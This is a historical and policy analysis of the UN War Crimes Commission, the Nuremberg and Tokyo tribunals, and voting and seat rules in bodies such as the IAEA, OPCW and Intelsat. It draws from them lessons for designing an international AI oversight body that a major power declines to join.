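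Each government paid its own delegate. The founders had agreed to divide the shared costs equally, but Luxembourg objected that this was unfair to small countries. In March 1944 the members agreed to pay £400 a year each and divide the remaining costs by a scale of units, with one unit for Luxembourg, 20 for Belgium and 100 for China. The British government provided free offices, which helped keep the Commission's total spending to about £48,000.

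Three committees did most of the work. Committee I, under the Belgian judge Marcel de Baer, examined the evidence. Committee II, under the American delegate Herbert Pell, dealt with enforcement, meaning how to find, arrest and try suspects. Committee III advised on law.

The founders had not intended the Commission to have such a large legal role. Britain had proposed a separate "Technical Committee" of lawyers close to their governments to advise on courts, procedure and the law to apply. The Commission's members feared that their work would stop whenever they had to refer a question to the committee. In January 1944 the British Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, agreed to drop the proposal, no other government objected, and the Commission took over the committee's intended functions. Britain had given up a way to keep legal policy in the hands of governments, and it soon regretted what the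 Commission did with its new freedom.

The member governments carried out the investigations themselves. Each set up a national office, usually under its justice ministry, to collect evidence and prepare charges. The Polish and Norwegian offices worked from London while Germany occupied their countries. The Polish office relied on military intelligence, the underground movement and the accounts of escaped prisoners.

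### One charge file, from Warsaw to the printed list

The Commission received one of its last files from Poland's national office on 11 December 1947, and a revised version the following month. According to Plesch and Sattler, Poland accused eleven German officials of pillaging its public forests between 1939 and 1944. They included the heads of the forestry administration in Kraków, Warsaw and Radom.

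The national office had to submit such a case on a standard form, identifying the offence and the offender, explaining how responsible he was and whether he had acted on orders, and describing the evidence. It also had to state his probable defence and whether there was a reasonable chance of conviction.

The Commission took 32 war crimes, including pillage, from a list drawn up at the Paris Peace Conference in 1919 and added indiscriminate mass arrests. It chose the old list partly because Italy and Japan had helped to write it and Germany had never objected, which made it harder to accuse the Allies of inventing crimes after the fact. Poland asked the Commission to decide whether excessive felling of state forests counted as pillage.

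Committee I met every week and examined each file with a delegate of the accusing government present. Nobody appeared for the accused, and the committee heard no witnesses under oath. It decided only whether there was a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to justify a trial if nobody rebutted it. The Commission compared this work to that of a grand jury. At first the committee sorted charges into A, B and C by how complete the evidence was, and later it listed people as accused, suspects or witnesses. In the forestry case, it accepted that the felling could be a war crime and listed most of the officials as accused.

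Once the committee had enough names, it closed the list and sent a draft to the full Commission. After the Commission approved the draft, the secretariat printed the list and distributed it to the authorities that could make arrests. The secretariat marked the lists secret until December 1946, originally because members feared that Germany would take revenge on Allied prisoners.

Poland still had to find the forestry officials and persuade the Allied commander of their zone to hand them over. No trial followed. Plesch and Sattler attribute this to the Commission's closure in March 1948, which is doubtful because the Commission never conducted trials and its closure left Poland free to try anyone it held. The more likely obstacle was getting hold of the accused. Poland's delegate had been raising the problem of extradition since June 1947.

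### What the lists contained

The Commission dealt with 8,178 files and issued 80 lists. The lists compiled in London named 281 military or other units and 36,529 people, of whom 24,453 were listed as accused, 9,520 as suspects and 2,556 as witnesses. About 94% of the people listed were German.

| Source of the charges | Germans listed |
|---|---|
| France | 12,546 |
| Poland | 7,805 |
| Belgium | 4,592 |
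| Netherlands | 2,423 |
| Yugoslavia | 1,926 |
| United Kingdom (including files from Australia, India and New Zealand) | 1,709 |
| Czechoslovakia | 1,543 |
| United States | 828 |
| Six other governments and the Commission itself | 898 |

Although the Soviet Union refused to join the Commission, Poland, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia remained members as they came under communist rule. Together they submitted about a third of the German names on its lists. But the Commission received no files from the Soviet Union itself, so the lists left out much of the worst violence of the war.

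Work began slowly, with only 464 files in 1944. That March the French delegate complained that governments had submitted barely 60 cases in five months, and that Committee I was asking for witnesses when the Germans had killed so many of them. The committee then began to list whole units where the crimes were so extensive that it could suspect every member, as with the SS regiment responsible for the massacre at Oradour-sur-Glane in France. The Commission also compiled two lists of its own, with 562 senior German officials whom no government had yet charged. Governments later charged about 250 of them.

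The committee rejected only 148 files and adjourned or returned another 306. This low rejection rate could mean that the national offices had already removed the weak cases, but the committee also heard only from the accusers, which would have given it fewer reasons to reject a file.

The Commission sometimes helped governments that were not members. It first refused to consider Ethiopia's charges from the Italian invasion of 1935–36, but later agreed and listed ten Italians. When Albania, another non-member, asked it to examine charges in February 1948, a majority voted no, partly because little time was left.

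### No power to arrest, try or compel

The Commission could not arrest or try anyone, order a government to produce evidence, or send investigators into the field as the International Criminal Court's prosecutor can today. In November 1944 it considered creating an investigating branch, with a headquarters in London and offices in the liberated countries. It dropped the idea because its staff was too small and some thought the branch would encroach on national sovereignty. After the war its second chairman, Lord Wright, proposed an investigation team at the headquarters of the Allied forces in Europe, but the British government ruled that out.

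The Soviet absence made the enforcement problem worse. In January 1946 the Control Council, through which the four occupying powers governed Germany, issued a law on the treatment of war criminals. It gave each zone's military commander the final decision on surrendering a suspect, and did not mention the lists of the United Nations War Crimes Commission. The Commission considered the omission "no doubt inevitable", since the Soviet Union was not a member. Some officers in the British zone then concluded that they could obtain prisoners without consulting the lists.

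After the Commission took up the matter, the British authorities agreed that they would normally surrender only people it had listed. The same practice applied in the American and French zones. The lists therefore affected who was surrendered in three of the four zones, but only because the commanders there chose to use them. The commanders still refused to surrender some listed people when they found the evidence too weak.

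By March 1947 the Commission had listed about 20,000 people, far more than the occupying armies could look for. It issued two shorter "priority" lists of the worst offenders, found that they had no effect, and stopped issuing them. De Baer had already suggested that the Commission itself trace suspects and hand them over, but his colleagues thought this impracticable.

### Disputes with London and Washington

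The British and American governments had not wanted an active Commission, fearing that Germany would take revenge on their captured soldiers. Kochavi writes that the Foreign Office saw the Commission largely as a way to quiet the exiled governments' demands for retribution and to give the impression that somebody was dealing with the problem.

One dispute concerned Germany's crimes against its own citizens. International law then defined war crimes as offences against enemy nationals, which left out German Jews. Pell, a former congressman and a friend of Roosevelt, wanted the Commission to cover all such crimes since Hitler came to power in January 1933. Committee III proposed a category for crimes committed because of race, nationality, religion or political belief, whatever the victim's citizenship. In November 1944 the British government replied that these were not war crimes, but that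 the Commission could collect evidence about them.

Another dispute was about courts. In September 1944 the Commission approved a draft treaty for an international court and recommended that Allied commanders set up mixed military tribunals in the meantime. The Foreign Office preferred that each country use its own military or civil courts. It asked Washington to help get the treaty proposal withdrawn and kept the Commission waiting for an answer.

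Hurst resigned in early January 1945. Sources give two explanations, which may both be true. The official history attributes the resignation to ill health made worse by overwork. Kochavi calls the medical reason ostensible and says Hurst found his position impossible because he could not find out his own government's views, let alone explain them to the other members.

Pell left the same month. The official history records his departure as a resignation, but according to Kochavi the State Department disliked his independence and manoeuvred to replace him with his deputy, Colonel Joseph Hodgson. Pell had repeatedly gone over its head to Roosevelt. The British government had feared that Pell would succeed Hurst as chairman, but the members elected Wright, a senior British judge who sat on the Commission as Australia's delegate. Australia's choice of a British judge must have strengthened Soviet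 suspicion of the dominions' seats.

The US government then came to support much of what Pell had wanted. Once the scale of the murder of Europe's Jews became public, American officials concluded that voters would not accept treating victims differently based on citizenship. Until then, the Commission's two most powerful members had probably hindered it at least as much as the Soviet absence.

### The branch in China

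At the founding meeting, China asked for a separate panel in Chungking, its wartime capital. The Commission set up a Far Eastern and Pacific Sub-Commission there, which first met in November 1944. Only states at war with Japan could join, so the Soviet Union would not have qualified until August 1945 in any case.

The Sub-Commission could schedule its own meetings and examine its own files, but had to send any recommendations to governments through London. About 90% of its cases came from China's national office. By the time the Sub-Commission closed in March 1947, it had issued 26 of the Commission's 80 lists, with 3,158 names. An American prosecuting officer wrote in January 1946 that this was "one of the most valuable aids that could be devised" for catching suspects.

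Even so, the Sub-Commission dealt with a small part of the problem. In October 1946 the Chinese authorities had about 160,000 complaints of Japanese atrocities and had used about 30,000 of the more serious ones to prepare charges.

### The Soviet Union's own commission

The Soviet government had set up its own investigating body, the Extraordinary State Commission, in November 1942. Its staff collected witness statements and examined graves as the Red Army recovered territory. It published the names of Germans it accused, while the London Commission kept its lists secret. Soviet courts also held trials sooner. The Soviets tried and hanged three Germans at Kharkov in December 1943, before the London Commission had adopted its rules of procedure.

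The two commissions never worked together, and both sides shared the blame. In October 1944 a Soviet diplomat told the Czechoslovak delegate, Bohuslav Ečer, that his government would supply any relevant material the Commission asked for. Four months later Ečer pointed out that his colleagues had still not considered the offer and urged them to send a delegation to Moscow, but they did not adopt the proposal. The Commission later sent its lists and other material to Soviet officials and received nothing in return.

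A national commission with no outside members could also cover up its own government's crimes. In January 1944 a special Soviet commission reported that German troops had shot thousands of captured Polish officers in the Katyn forest. In fact the Soviet secret police had killed them in 1940, as Moscow admitted fifty years later. Soviet membership of the London Commission might not have prevented the cover-up, since that commission had no investigators of its own, but its Polish delegate could have challenged the Soviet account.

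### How the Soviet Union joined at Nuremberg

The Soviet Union took part in joint prosecutions through a new body with far fewer members. In the London Agreement of 8 August 1945, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union created an international tribunal to try German leaders whose crimes had no single location. Under its charter, each country appointed one judge, one alternate and one chief prosecutor.

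With only four seats, nobody had to decide how many votes an empire or a federation deserved. The Soviet Union also helped negotiate the rules from the start, instead of being invited to join someone else's plan, and it could present its own evidence in court. Nineteen smaller states, including Belgium, Poland and Czechoslovakia, later joined the agreement, but the arrangement gave them no judge and no chief prosecutor.

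Article 14 of the London Charter made the four chief prosecutors into a committee. They had to agree on a plan for dividing the work, make the final choice of defendants, approve the indictment and submit it to the tribunal, and draft rules of procedure. They decided by majority vote, and the chair rotated, as Moscow had wanted for the Commission.

Because the four prosecutors could easily split two against two, the charter included a rule for ties over whom to try and on which charges. In a tie, the prosecutor who wanted to try the defendant or bring the charge prevailed. If the Soviet prosecutor named a defendant and only the French prosecutor agreed, for example, the Americans and British could not keep that person out. Each power therefore needed one ally to add a defendant or charge, and none had a veto. The rule made deadlock on these questions impossible, but it also made the indictment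 longer.

The judges had a different rule. Their president could break most ties, but they could convict or sentence a defendant only if at least three of the four agreed.

At the trial, the Americans presented the charge of a common plan to commit the crimes, and the British the charge of waging aggressive war. The French dealt with war crimes and crimes against humanity in western Europe, and the Soviets with those in the east. This division let each government present the part of the case that mattered most to it. It also let the Soviet prosecutors include the Katyn massacre in the indictment, despite American and British doubts. The tribunal heard witnesses from both sides and left Katyn out of its judgment.

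The War Crimes Commission began supplying evidence to the new prosecutors. Robert Jackson, the American chief prosecutor, attended one of its meetings in July 1945 and asked the member governments for reports on the German occupation of their countries. Many sent evidence that the prosecutors used. Article 21 of the charter required the judges to accept official Allied reports, including those of national war crimes commissions, without further proof. Soviet and western findings therefore reached the same court, although the commissions that produced them had never co-operated.

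### Tokyo's single chief prosecutor

The tribunal for Japan's leaders gave the United States much more control. General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander of the occupation, established it by proclamation in January 1946. He appointed the judges from names that the participating governments submitted, and chose the president himself. He could also reduce the sentences.

| | Nuremberg | Tokyo |
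|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreement of four governments | Proclamation by the Allied commander |
| Judges | Four, one from each government | Eleven, chosen from governments' nominees |
| President | Elected by the judges | Appointed by MacArthur |
| Prosecution | Four equal chief prosecutors | One chief of counsel, with associates |

MacArthur's charter made a single chief of counsel, the American lawyer Joseph Keenan, responsible for investigation and prosecution. Any country that had been at war with Japan could appoint an associate to assist him. The associates had no formal vote, so the prosecution needed no rule for ties.

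The Soviet Union took part on these terms too, with one of the eleven judges and one associate prosecutor. It had fought Japan for less than a month and had no share in running the occupation comparable to its zone in Germany, so it had less to bargain with. Its prosecutors arrived in April 1946, after the defendants had been chosen, but still persuaded their colleagues to add two more, the former foreign minister Mamoru Shigemitsu and General Yoshijiro Umezu.

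Moscow refused to join the War Crimes Commission in 1943, but it did not object to joint prosecution as such. It later accepted equality with three other powers at Nuremberg and a junior position at Tokyo. Had it stayed away from either, it would have missed a trial of enemy leaders. The Commission could offer it only a share in compiling lists of suspects, which it could do alone.

### The closure, and whether the Commission mattered

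In April 1947 the British delegate suggested that Committee I stop work at the end of May and the whole Commission by the end of the year. Members of Parliament and newspapers in Britain were calling for an end to the trials. De Baer replied that charges were still arriving steadily, because the formerly occupied countries had tried their own collaborators first. The members postponed a decision, and in the autumn they chose 31 March 1948 as the closing date. National offices then hurried to submit their remaining charges, sending up to 120 a week.

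Plesch and Sattler blame the "hasty" closure on Britain and above all the United States. They follow the historian Christopher Simpson, who argues that American officials wanted to bring former Nazis back into West German public life. The timing fits, since 1947 was the Commission's busiest year and the American government was by then more interested in rebuilding Germany than punishing it. The official history, however, records a British proposal and general fatigue with the trials. Its compilers worked for the Commission's member governments, so their silence about American pressure is weak evidence against it.

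The Commission's records went to the United Nations, which kept them closed for decades. From 1987 researchers could in theory apply for access, but they needed the support of their country's UN mission and approval from the Secretary-General's office. The UN opened the minutes and trial summaries more widely in 2011, and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum made a full copy available in 2014. This secrecy helps explain why historians paid the Commission so little attention. It had one defensible purpose, which was to protect the thousands of people who were accused in the files but never tried.

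Dan Plesch and his co-authors see the Commission as an effective body that governments later hid from view. They also see it as a model of how an international body can support national prosecutions instead of replacing them. *UN War Crimes Commission and International Law*, by Plesch, Weiss and Owen, contrasts the 24 defendants indicted at Nuremberg with the 8,178 cases that the Commission "approved" and the almost 2,000 trials in national and military courts.

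Plesch and Sattler overstate some figures. The 8,178 cases are all those on which the Commission reached a decision, including the ones it rejected. They also write that the trials ended in death or prison sentences for more than 24,000 people, but in the Commission's table that is roughly the number of people accused. Of those, 18,496 come from a Czechoslovak count that mixes war criminals with local collaborators. Without that count, the table has 1,993 cases, 6,264 accused and 5,236 convictions.

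It is also hard to tell how many of those convictions depended on the Commission. American military courts in Europe tried 1,672 people, twice the number of Germans the United States had submitted for listing, although other governments may have listed some of the rest. From June 1946 the Commission also let governments list people after their conviction, so a convicted person's presence on a list does not prove that the list led to the arrest.

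The contrary view, that the Commission was marginal, is best supported by its part in the Nuremberg trial. The Commission described its role in the London Agreement as indirect. Kochavi gives it more credit because it had discussed criminal organisations, mixed military courts and crimes by a state against its own nationals before American planners adopted these ideas. But he also notes that it settled its position on several of them only after the US government had acted.

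The Commission probably mattered most to countries such as Belgium and Poland, which had many victims and no occupation zone in Germany. In the western zones, the Commission's listing of a suspect gave these countries a recognised way to request the suspect's surrender. Historians could measure this benefit better by matching the now-open charge files with records of arrests and surrenders.

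## Choosing the legal form, the council and the voting rule

The War Crimes Commission could be founded on the minutes of a meeting because its members promised little beyond sending it files. Founders who want inspectors with a right of entry, or a court that can try people, need governments to accept legal duties. Several legal forms can create such duties, and they differ in how long they take to set up and who can block them. The founders must then decide which states sit on the council and how many votes it needs to act. An absent power has no vote, but it can pressure members that depend on it, and the voting rule determines how much that pressure can achieve.

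### Treaty, UN organ, opt-in agreement or informal arrangement

A new treaty can give a body any power its members will accept, but negotiating one is slow. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953, and the IAEA's Statute took effect in July 1957. Mayhew (2026) recounts in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* that the United States negotiated a first draft with seven other states, revised it in a group of twelve that included the Soviet Union, and then took it to a conference of 86. The twelve had already made their compromises and were reluctant to let the conference reopen them. Willing states can use the same sequence without a major power, but a small group cannot settle the objections of a government that is not taking part.

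Placing the body inside the United Nations saves founders from building a new organisation, but the absent power is usually a UN member. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, where Baruch presented his plan, depended on the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the UN dissolved it in 1952. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, which can set up its own bodies. In December 2016, the Assembly created an office to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, despite Russia's objections. But the Assembly cannot require a state to admit investigators, and the office's staff could not work inside Syria while Bashar al-Assad was in power.

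Willing states can also use a regional organisation that many of them belong to. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, lets some of its members run and pay for a project that the rest do not want to join. It calls this a partial agreement, or an "enlarged" partial agreement if non-member states can take part. The participants get an existing secretariat, financial rules and legal immunities.

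An informal arrangement is the quickest to set up, because parliaments do not have to ratify anything. CoCom, the Western group that restricted exports to communist countries during the Cold War, worked without a treaty and decided by unanimity. Its members had to rely on national laws to carry out what they agreed.

| Form | What it takes to start | How an absent power could block it | Powers it can have |
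|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | The ratifications its own text requires | Only if the text makes that power's ratification necessary | Any that the members accept |
| UN organ | A vote in the Security Council or General Assembly | By veto in the Council; in the Assembly it needs enough allies | Binding on states only if the Security Council acts |
| Opt-in agreement | Permission from the host organisation, then consent from each participant | By voting against permission, if it belongs to the host | Limited by the host's mandate, unless a separate treaty adds more |
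| Informal arrangement | A meeting | No direct way | Those that members' national laws already allow |

Founders can combine these forms, as the states that are now setting up a court to try Russia's leaders have done.

### The tribunal on aggression against Ukraine

The International Criminal Court can try Russians for war crimes committed in Ukraine, but not for the decision to invade. Its rules on the crime of aggression exempt citizens of non-members unless the Security Council refers the case, and Russia would veto a referral. Ukraine and the Council of Europe therefore signed an agreement on 25 June 2025 to establish a Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression, with the tribunal's statute attached. Russia could not obstruct this as a member, because the Council of Europe had expelled it three years earlier.

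The two-party agreement creates the court, and an enlarged partial agreement funds and manages it. This division lets Ukraine contribute its authority over crimes on its territory, while other states can support the court without each negotiating a treaty with Ukraine. JURIST's *Reimagining International Justice* (2025) argues that the arrangement avoids the usual diplomatic deadlock.

On 15 May 2026, representatives of 34 European states, the European Union, Australia and Costa Rica adopted the enlarged partial agreement and declared they intended to join. Twelve Council of Europe members, including Hungary, Serbia and Türkiye, are not on the list in the organisation's *135th Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2026). Under a unanimity rule, any of the twelve could have blocked the agreement. By late November the number of participants had risen to 39, according to Ukraine's foreign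 minister, Andrii Sybiha.

The participants will run the tribunal through a Management Committee. Under the draft statute in the Council of Europe's *Consequences of the Aggression of the Russian Federation against Ukraine* (2026), the Committee approves the budget and elects the judges and prosecutor, but its members promise not to influence how those officials handle cases. Each member has one vote, and substantive decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast. The Committee can expel a member that impedes its work.

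Any state that voted for the February 2023 UN resolution calling for peace and accountability in Ukraine may join by sending a notification. The United States qualifies both because it voted for the resolution and because it is an observer at the Council of Europe. China abstained, so it would probably need the Committee's permission. A cautious state can become an associate member, which may speak and pays only what it chooses, but can vote only in years when it pays as much as the Committee recommends.

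Major contributors have more say over the tribunal than the rule of one vote each suggests. The agreement takes effect only when the major contributors among the ratifying states consent and the participants accept the budget. The tribunal will begin with a preparatory phase, in which it recruits staff and adopts rules. It can investigate and hold trials only after two-thirds of the members, including every major contributor, vote to allow it. Major contributors have no such veto over the Committee's ordinary decisions.

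Ukraine's parliament voted to join on 25 November 2026, and President Zelenskyy signed the law three days later. Sybiha said the tribunal needed at least 16 ratifications to start work in 2027, according to LB.ua's *Україна приєдналася до Керівного комітету Спецтрибуналу* (2026). The May decision is slightly more demanding, since it requires a number "higher than 16" and also the major contributors' consent. Finland's government had sent its proposal to parliament by late November, according to UA.News' *Zelenskyy signed a law on Ukraine's participation in the administration*.

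The Management Committee cannot form until the agreement takes effect, as ULAG's *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression* (2026) explains, so the tribunal still has no elected judges or prosecutor. A first €10 million from the European Union arrived in January 2026, according to Babel's *EU to join Special Tribunal for the Crime of Russian Aggression* (2026). In July the Dutch government agreed to host the trials as well as the preparations. But before the tribunal can exercise its powers in the Netherlands, states must conclude ten co-operation agreements with it and make enough commitments to protect witnesses and hold prisoners.

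JURIST is therefore right about only part of the problem. The opt-in form removed the objections of Russia and of reluctant European governments, but national ratification was still required, and seventeen months after the signing in Strasbourg the tribunal could not open an investigation. Even when it can, most arrests will depend on Russia's cooperation or on suspects travelling abroad.

The same form could suit an AI body. Twelve of the 20 countries behind the Norway-Finland call belong to the Council of Europe, and the other eight could join an enlarged agreement as Australia and Costa Rica are doing. But the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its work, so an AI body there could hardly inspect military systems. China would probably also regard a European host as one of the "exclusive small circles" that its ambassador attacked.

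### How states fill a council

The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its Board of Governors for states with advanced nuclear technology. The outgoing Board designates these members each year, and the full membership elects the other 22 by region. The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) lists the United States, China and Russia among the designated members for 2025–26. These seats are permanent in practice, which makes membership more attractive to a major power.

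Smaller states disliked the idea from the start. The first American draft proposed 16 seats, ten of them for suppliers of nuclear material or technical help. According to Mayhew, Israel complained that no major organisation used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body, and India warned of a colonial situation in the atomic age. Belgium, which then produced much of the world's uranium ore through its colony in the Congo, replied that without the producers there would be no agency. The twelve negotiating states settled on 23 seats and named eight regions from which members had to come.

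States must win election to all 41 seats on the OPCW's Executive Council. Members serve two-year terms, and each region has a fixed number of seats, from five for eastern Europe to ten for western Europe and its partners. The regions consider the size of states' chemical industries when filling them. The test-ban treaty sets out a similar arrangement for its future 51-member council.

| | IAEA Board of Governors | OPCW Executive Council | Test-ban Executive Council |
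|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 35 | 41 | 51 |
| How states get them | 13 designated for technology, 22 elected | All elected by region | All elected by region |
| Usual majority on substance | More than half of votes cast | Two-thirds of all members (28) | Two-thirds of all members (34) |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Secretariat asks and the Board can insist | 31 votes stop it | 30 votes start it |

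Russia's recent experience shows that the method of selection affects whether members can remove a rival from a council. In 2023 the OPCW's members voted Russia off the Executive Council for the first time and elected Ukraine. FDD (2024), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Moscow, reported the result with approval. The IAEA's members cannot vote Russia off the Board in this way, because it holds its seat by designation. In a June 2026 statement published by EEAS (2026), the European Union called Russia's conduct as a designated Board member "unacceptable" but acknowledged that the designation followed from the Statute.

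A founder who wants to attract a major power would offer it a designated council seat, while one who fears obstruction would prefer elections. The case for a designated seat is stronger when the power has something the body cannot get elsewhere. Russia has many nuclear facilities and much expertise in the field, so the IAEA would lose more by driving Russia away than the OPCW lost by voting it off the council.

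How a council counts abstentions can also decide a vote. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The Board counts only the votes cast, so 19 were more than enough. Under the OPCW's rule of two-thirds of all members, the resolution would have failed because it would have needed 24. Abstaining is the easiest course for a government under pressure from a larger one, so a body whose members depend on an absent power should avoid rules that treat an abstention as a vote against.

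### Votes to start and to stop an inspection

The chemical and test-ban treaties each let a member request a short-notice inspection of another member's territory. Under the chemical treaty, the inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it, which negotiators of the test-ban treaty called a "red light" rule. The test-ban treaty uses a "green light" rule, so an inspection requires the council's approval.

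The OPCW has a red-light rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the council has 12 hours from receiving an inspection request to reject it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Rejection requires three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the requesting state nor the state under suspicion may vote. Meanwhile, the Director-General prepares the inspection team, and the inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives.

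Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection can start only if at least 30 of the 51 council members vote for it within 96 hours. FAS's *Article IV* describes this threshold as a compromise that allowed negotiators to conclude the treaty, since some states had wanted automatic approval and others a two-thirds vote. After 25 days, inspectors may continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them. They need another majority vote to drill for radioactive samples.

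An outside power would find it harder to protect an ally from a chemical inspection than from a nuclear test inspection. To stop a chemical inspection, it would have to persuade 31 governments to vote openly against it within 12 hours. A nuclear test inspection needs yes votes from 30 of the 51 council members, so the outside power could block it by getting 22 to vote no, abstain or stay away. A government that relies on the outside power for weapons, loans or computer chips could justify abstaining by saying that it needed more time to study the evidence.

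The body cannot inspect a non-member, so if the absent power tried to block an inspection, it would usually be to protect someone else. In an AI body without the United States, for example, the US government might want to keep inspectors out of an American company's data centre in a member state. A red-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, would make this harder.

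Abuse is the main argument against the red-light rule. A member close to the absent power could request inspections to harass a rival or learn its commercial secrets, and the council would struggle to find 31 votes in half a day. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state protect sensitive equipment and information, and the council can ask a state that abused its right to pay some of the costs. The test-ban treaty goes further, according to the text the CTBTO publishes, by letting its council suspend such a state's right to request inspections or sit on the council.

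No OPCW member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. After the United States and its allies bombed Syrian chemical sites in 2018, the arms control specialist Paul Walker asked why Washington had not requested an inspection if it knew so much about them. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up his question. An easy voting rule does not help if the member with the evidence never makes a request. The problem is worse when the best-informed government is outside the body, because only members can request an inspection.

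The red-light rule is still the better default for an AI body that starts without a major power. Founders could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring two or three members to make a request together and limiting how often they can do so.

### Counting who can decide

Some councils give members different numbers of votes, for instance according to what they pay, but a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index measures power by the share of cases in which a member's vote decides the result.

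Suppose five members, A to E, have 35, 30, 15, 10 and 10 votes respectively, and a decision needs 60. Of the 32 possible combinations of supporters, 12 reach 60 votes. For each of the 12, the index counts the decisive members, meaning those whose departure would bring the total below 60. If A, C and D vote together, they have exactly 60, so each is decisive. If A, B and C vote together, they have 80, so A and B are decisive but C is not.

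The 12 winning combinations contain 24 decisive votes. A casts ten of them, B six, C four, and D and E two each. Measured by share of decisive votes, A has about 42% of the power with 35% of the votes, while D and E each have about 8% of the power with 10% of the votes.

Suppose A declines to join. The other four have 65 votes in total, and their power depends on where the founders set the threshold.

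| Member and votes | All five join, 60 needed | A absent, 60 needed | A absent, 39 needed | A absent, 33 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (35) | 42% | – | – | – |
| B (30) | 25% | 25% | 70% | 50% |
| C (15) | 17% | 25% | 10% | 17% |
| D (10) | 8% | 25% | 10% | 17% |
| E (10) | 8% | 25% | 10% | 17% |

If the charter still requires 60 votes, each of the four members has a veto, because the other three have only 55 votes if even the smallest member dissents. Founders could cause this by accident if they write the threshold as a number of votes and forget to change it.

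Keeping the threshold at 60% of the smaller total sets it at 39 votes. No decision can then pass without B, because C, D and E have only 35 votes together, while B needs the support of any one of them. B's index rises to 70%, although it holds less than half the votes, and C has no more power than D or E despite having more votes.

With a simple majority of 33, the three smaller members can outvote B. B still has half the power, but no member has a veto. A lower threshold may therefore suit a smaller body, although B might refuse to fund decisions it could not block.

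The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, which is unrealistic when some of them rely on the absent power. Suppose D gets its advanced chips from the absent power, A. If a decision needs 60 votes, A can block anything by persuading D to abstain, so it has a veto in a body that it does not fund and whose rules do not bind it. If 39 votes are enough, A would have to win over either B or all of C, D and E. With a threshold of 33, it would need at least two members. Founders can calculate how few dependent members could block a decision under their own draft.

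### Intelsat and the Soviet alternative

Intelsat, founded to build and run a worldwide network of communications satellites, began work in August 1964 with weighted votes and without a major rival power among its members. Its interim agreement needed only two governments to take effect and did so on the day it opened for signature. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) budgeted $200 million for the first satellites and gave each participant a quota of the cost. A participant's quota was also its share of ownership and its number of votes on the governing committee.

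Governments signed the main agreement, and each then either signed a second, commercial agreement itself or chose a company to sign it. The United States chose Comsat, a private corporation that Congress had authorised two years earlier. Comsat had 61% of the votes and managed the design, construction and operation of the satellites for the other signatories.

The founders tried to prevent Comsat from deciding everything alone. On budgets, major contracts, launches and similar matters, a proposal needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. Comsat had 61 votes, so a proposal needed 73.5. Comsat therefore needed partners with at least 12.5 votes, but the other members had only 39 and could pass nothing on these subjects without Comsat. If the committee could not agree on certain urgent matters within 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5, which made it easier for Comsat to find partners.

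States outside the original list could join later, and the other members' quotas would shrink in proportion. But the founders limited the newcomers' original quotas to 17% in total. Even if newcomers had taken the full 17%, Comsat would still have had just over half the votes.

The Soviet Union refused a 1964 invitation to join Intelsat. The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972) reports that Moscow would have received 0.5% of the votes, because the formula reflected investment in the system and use of it. Moscow also objected to Intelsat's aim to create a "single" world system, which seemed to leave no place for its own Molniya satellites. Its last objection was that only members of the International Telecommunication Union could join, which excluded East Germany, North Korea, North Vietnam and the People's Republic of China.

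A Soviet share of 0.5% was hard to defend politically. The formula was based on how many international calls a country was likely to send through the system. It left out the Soviet Union's ability to build and launch satellites on its own, which was the reason its membership would have mattered. An AI body that weighted votes by current compute could make the same mistake with a power that was behind but catching up.

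In April 1967 the Soviet government proposed its own organisation, Intersputnik, to eight allies. Intersputnik's main attraction was that each country would have one vote. The sponsors presented the plan at a UN conference in Vienna in August 1968. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, one of the sponsors, soon embarrassed them. They signed the final agreement in November 1971.

Equality among Intersputnik's members was mostly formal. Only the Soviet Union could make and launch the satellites, and the headquarters was in Moscow. The CIA concluded that the Soviet Union would decide every important policy whatever the voting rule. The CIA's analysts worked for the rival government, but they were writing a secret memorandum for American officials, so they had little reason to flatter Intelsat.

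By May 1972 Intelsat had 83 members, seven working satellites and more than 50 ground stations, while Intersputnik had nine members and was still testing a prototype. By then Moscow wanted some co-operation. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to use both Intelsat and Molniya satellites for their emergency "hot line", in an arrangement drafted so that the Soviet Union did not have to deal formally with Intelsat.

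Intelsat did well without the Soviet Union because its members were buying a service, such as telephone calls between London and New York, that worked whether or not Moscow took part. An inspectorate would not have that advantage if the main danger lay in the absent power's laboratories. Intelsat's record therefore supports weighted voting mainly for shared facilities, such as a joint testing centre that members would pay for and use.

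Members also resented Comsat's dominance. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in February 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the governing board, and the other governors shared any excess equally. Management was to pass from Comsat to a director general.

### Holding a seat open or redistributing it

Founders who hope that the absent power will join later can keep a place for it or share out its votes among themselves. An empty seat doesn't affect decisions if each member has one vote and the council counts only votes cast, but if the council counts all seats, the empty one has the effect of a permanent vote against every proposal. In the example with five members, keeping A's 35 votes in the total gives every other member a veto.

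The members could divide those 35 votes in proportion to the votes they already have, as Intelsat did with the quota of a member that withdrew. This would have the same effect as lowering the threshold to 39, and B would hold 70% of the power. The members could instead divide the votes equally, as Intelsat's permanent agreement did with votes above the 40% limit. B would have 38.75 votes, C 23.75, and D and E 18.75 each. If the threshold stayed at 60, B and C would each have a third of the power and D and E a sixth each, and no member would have a veto.

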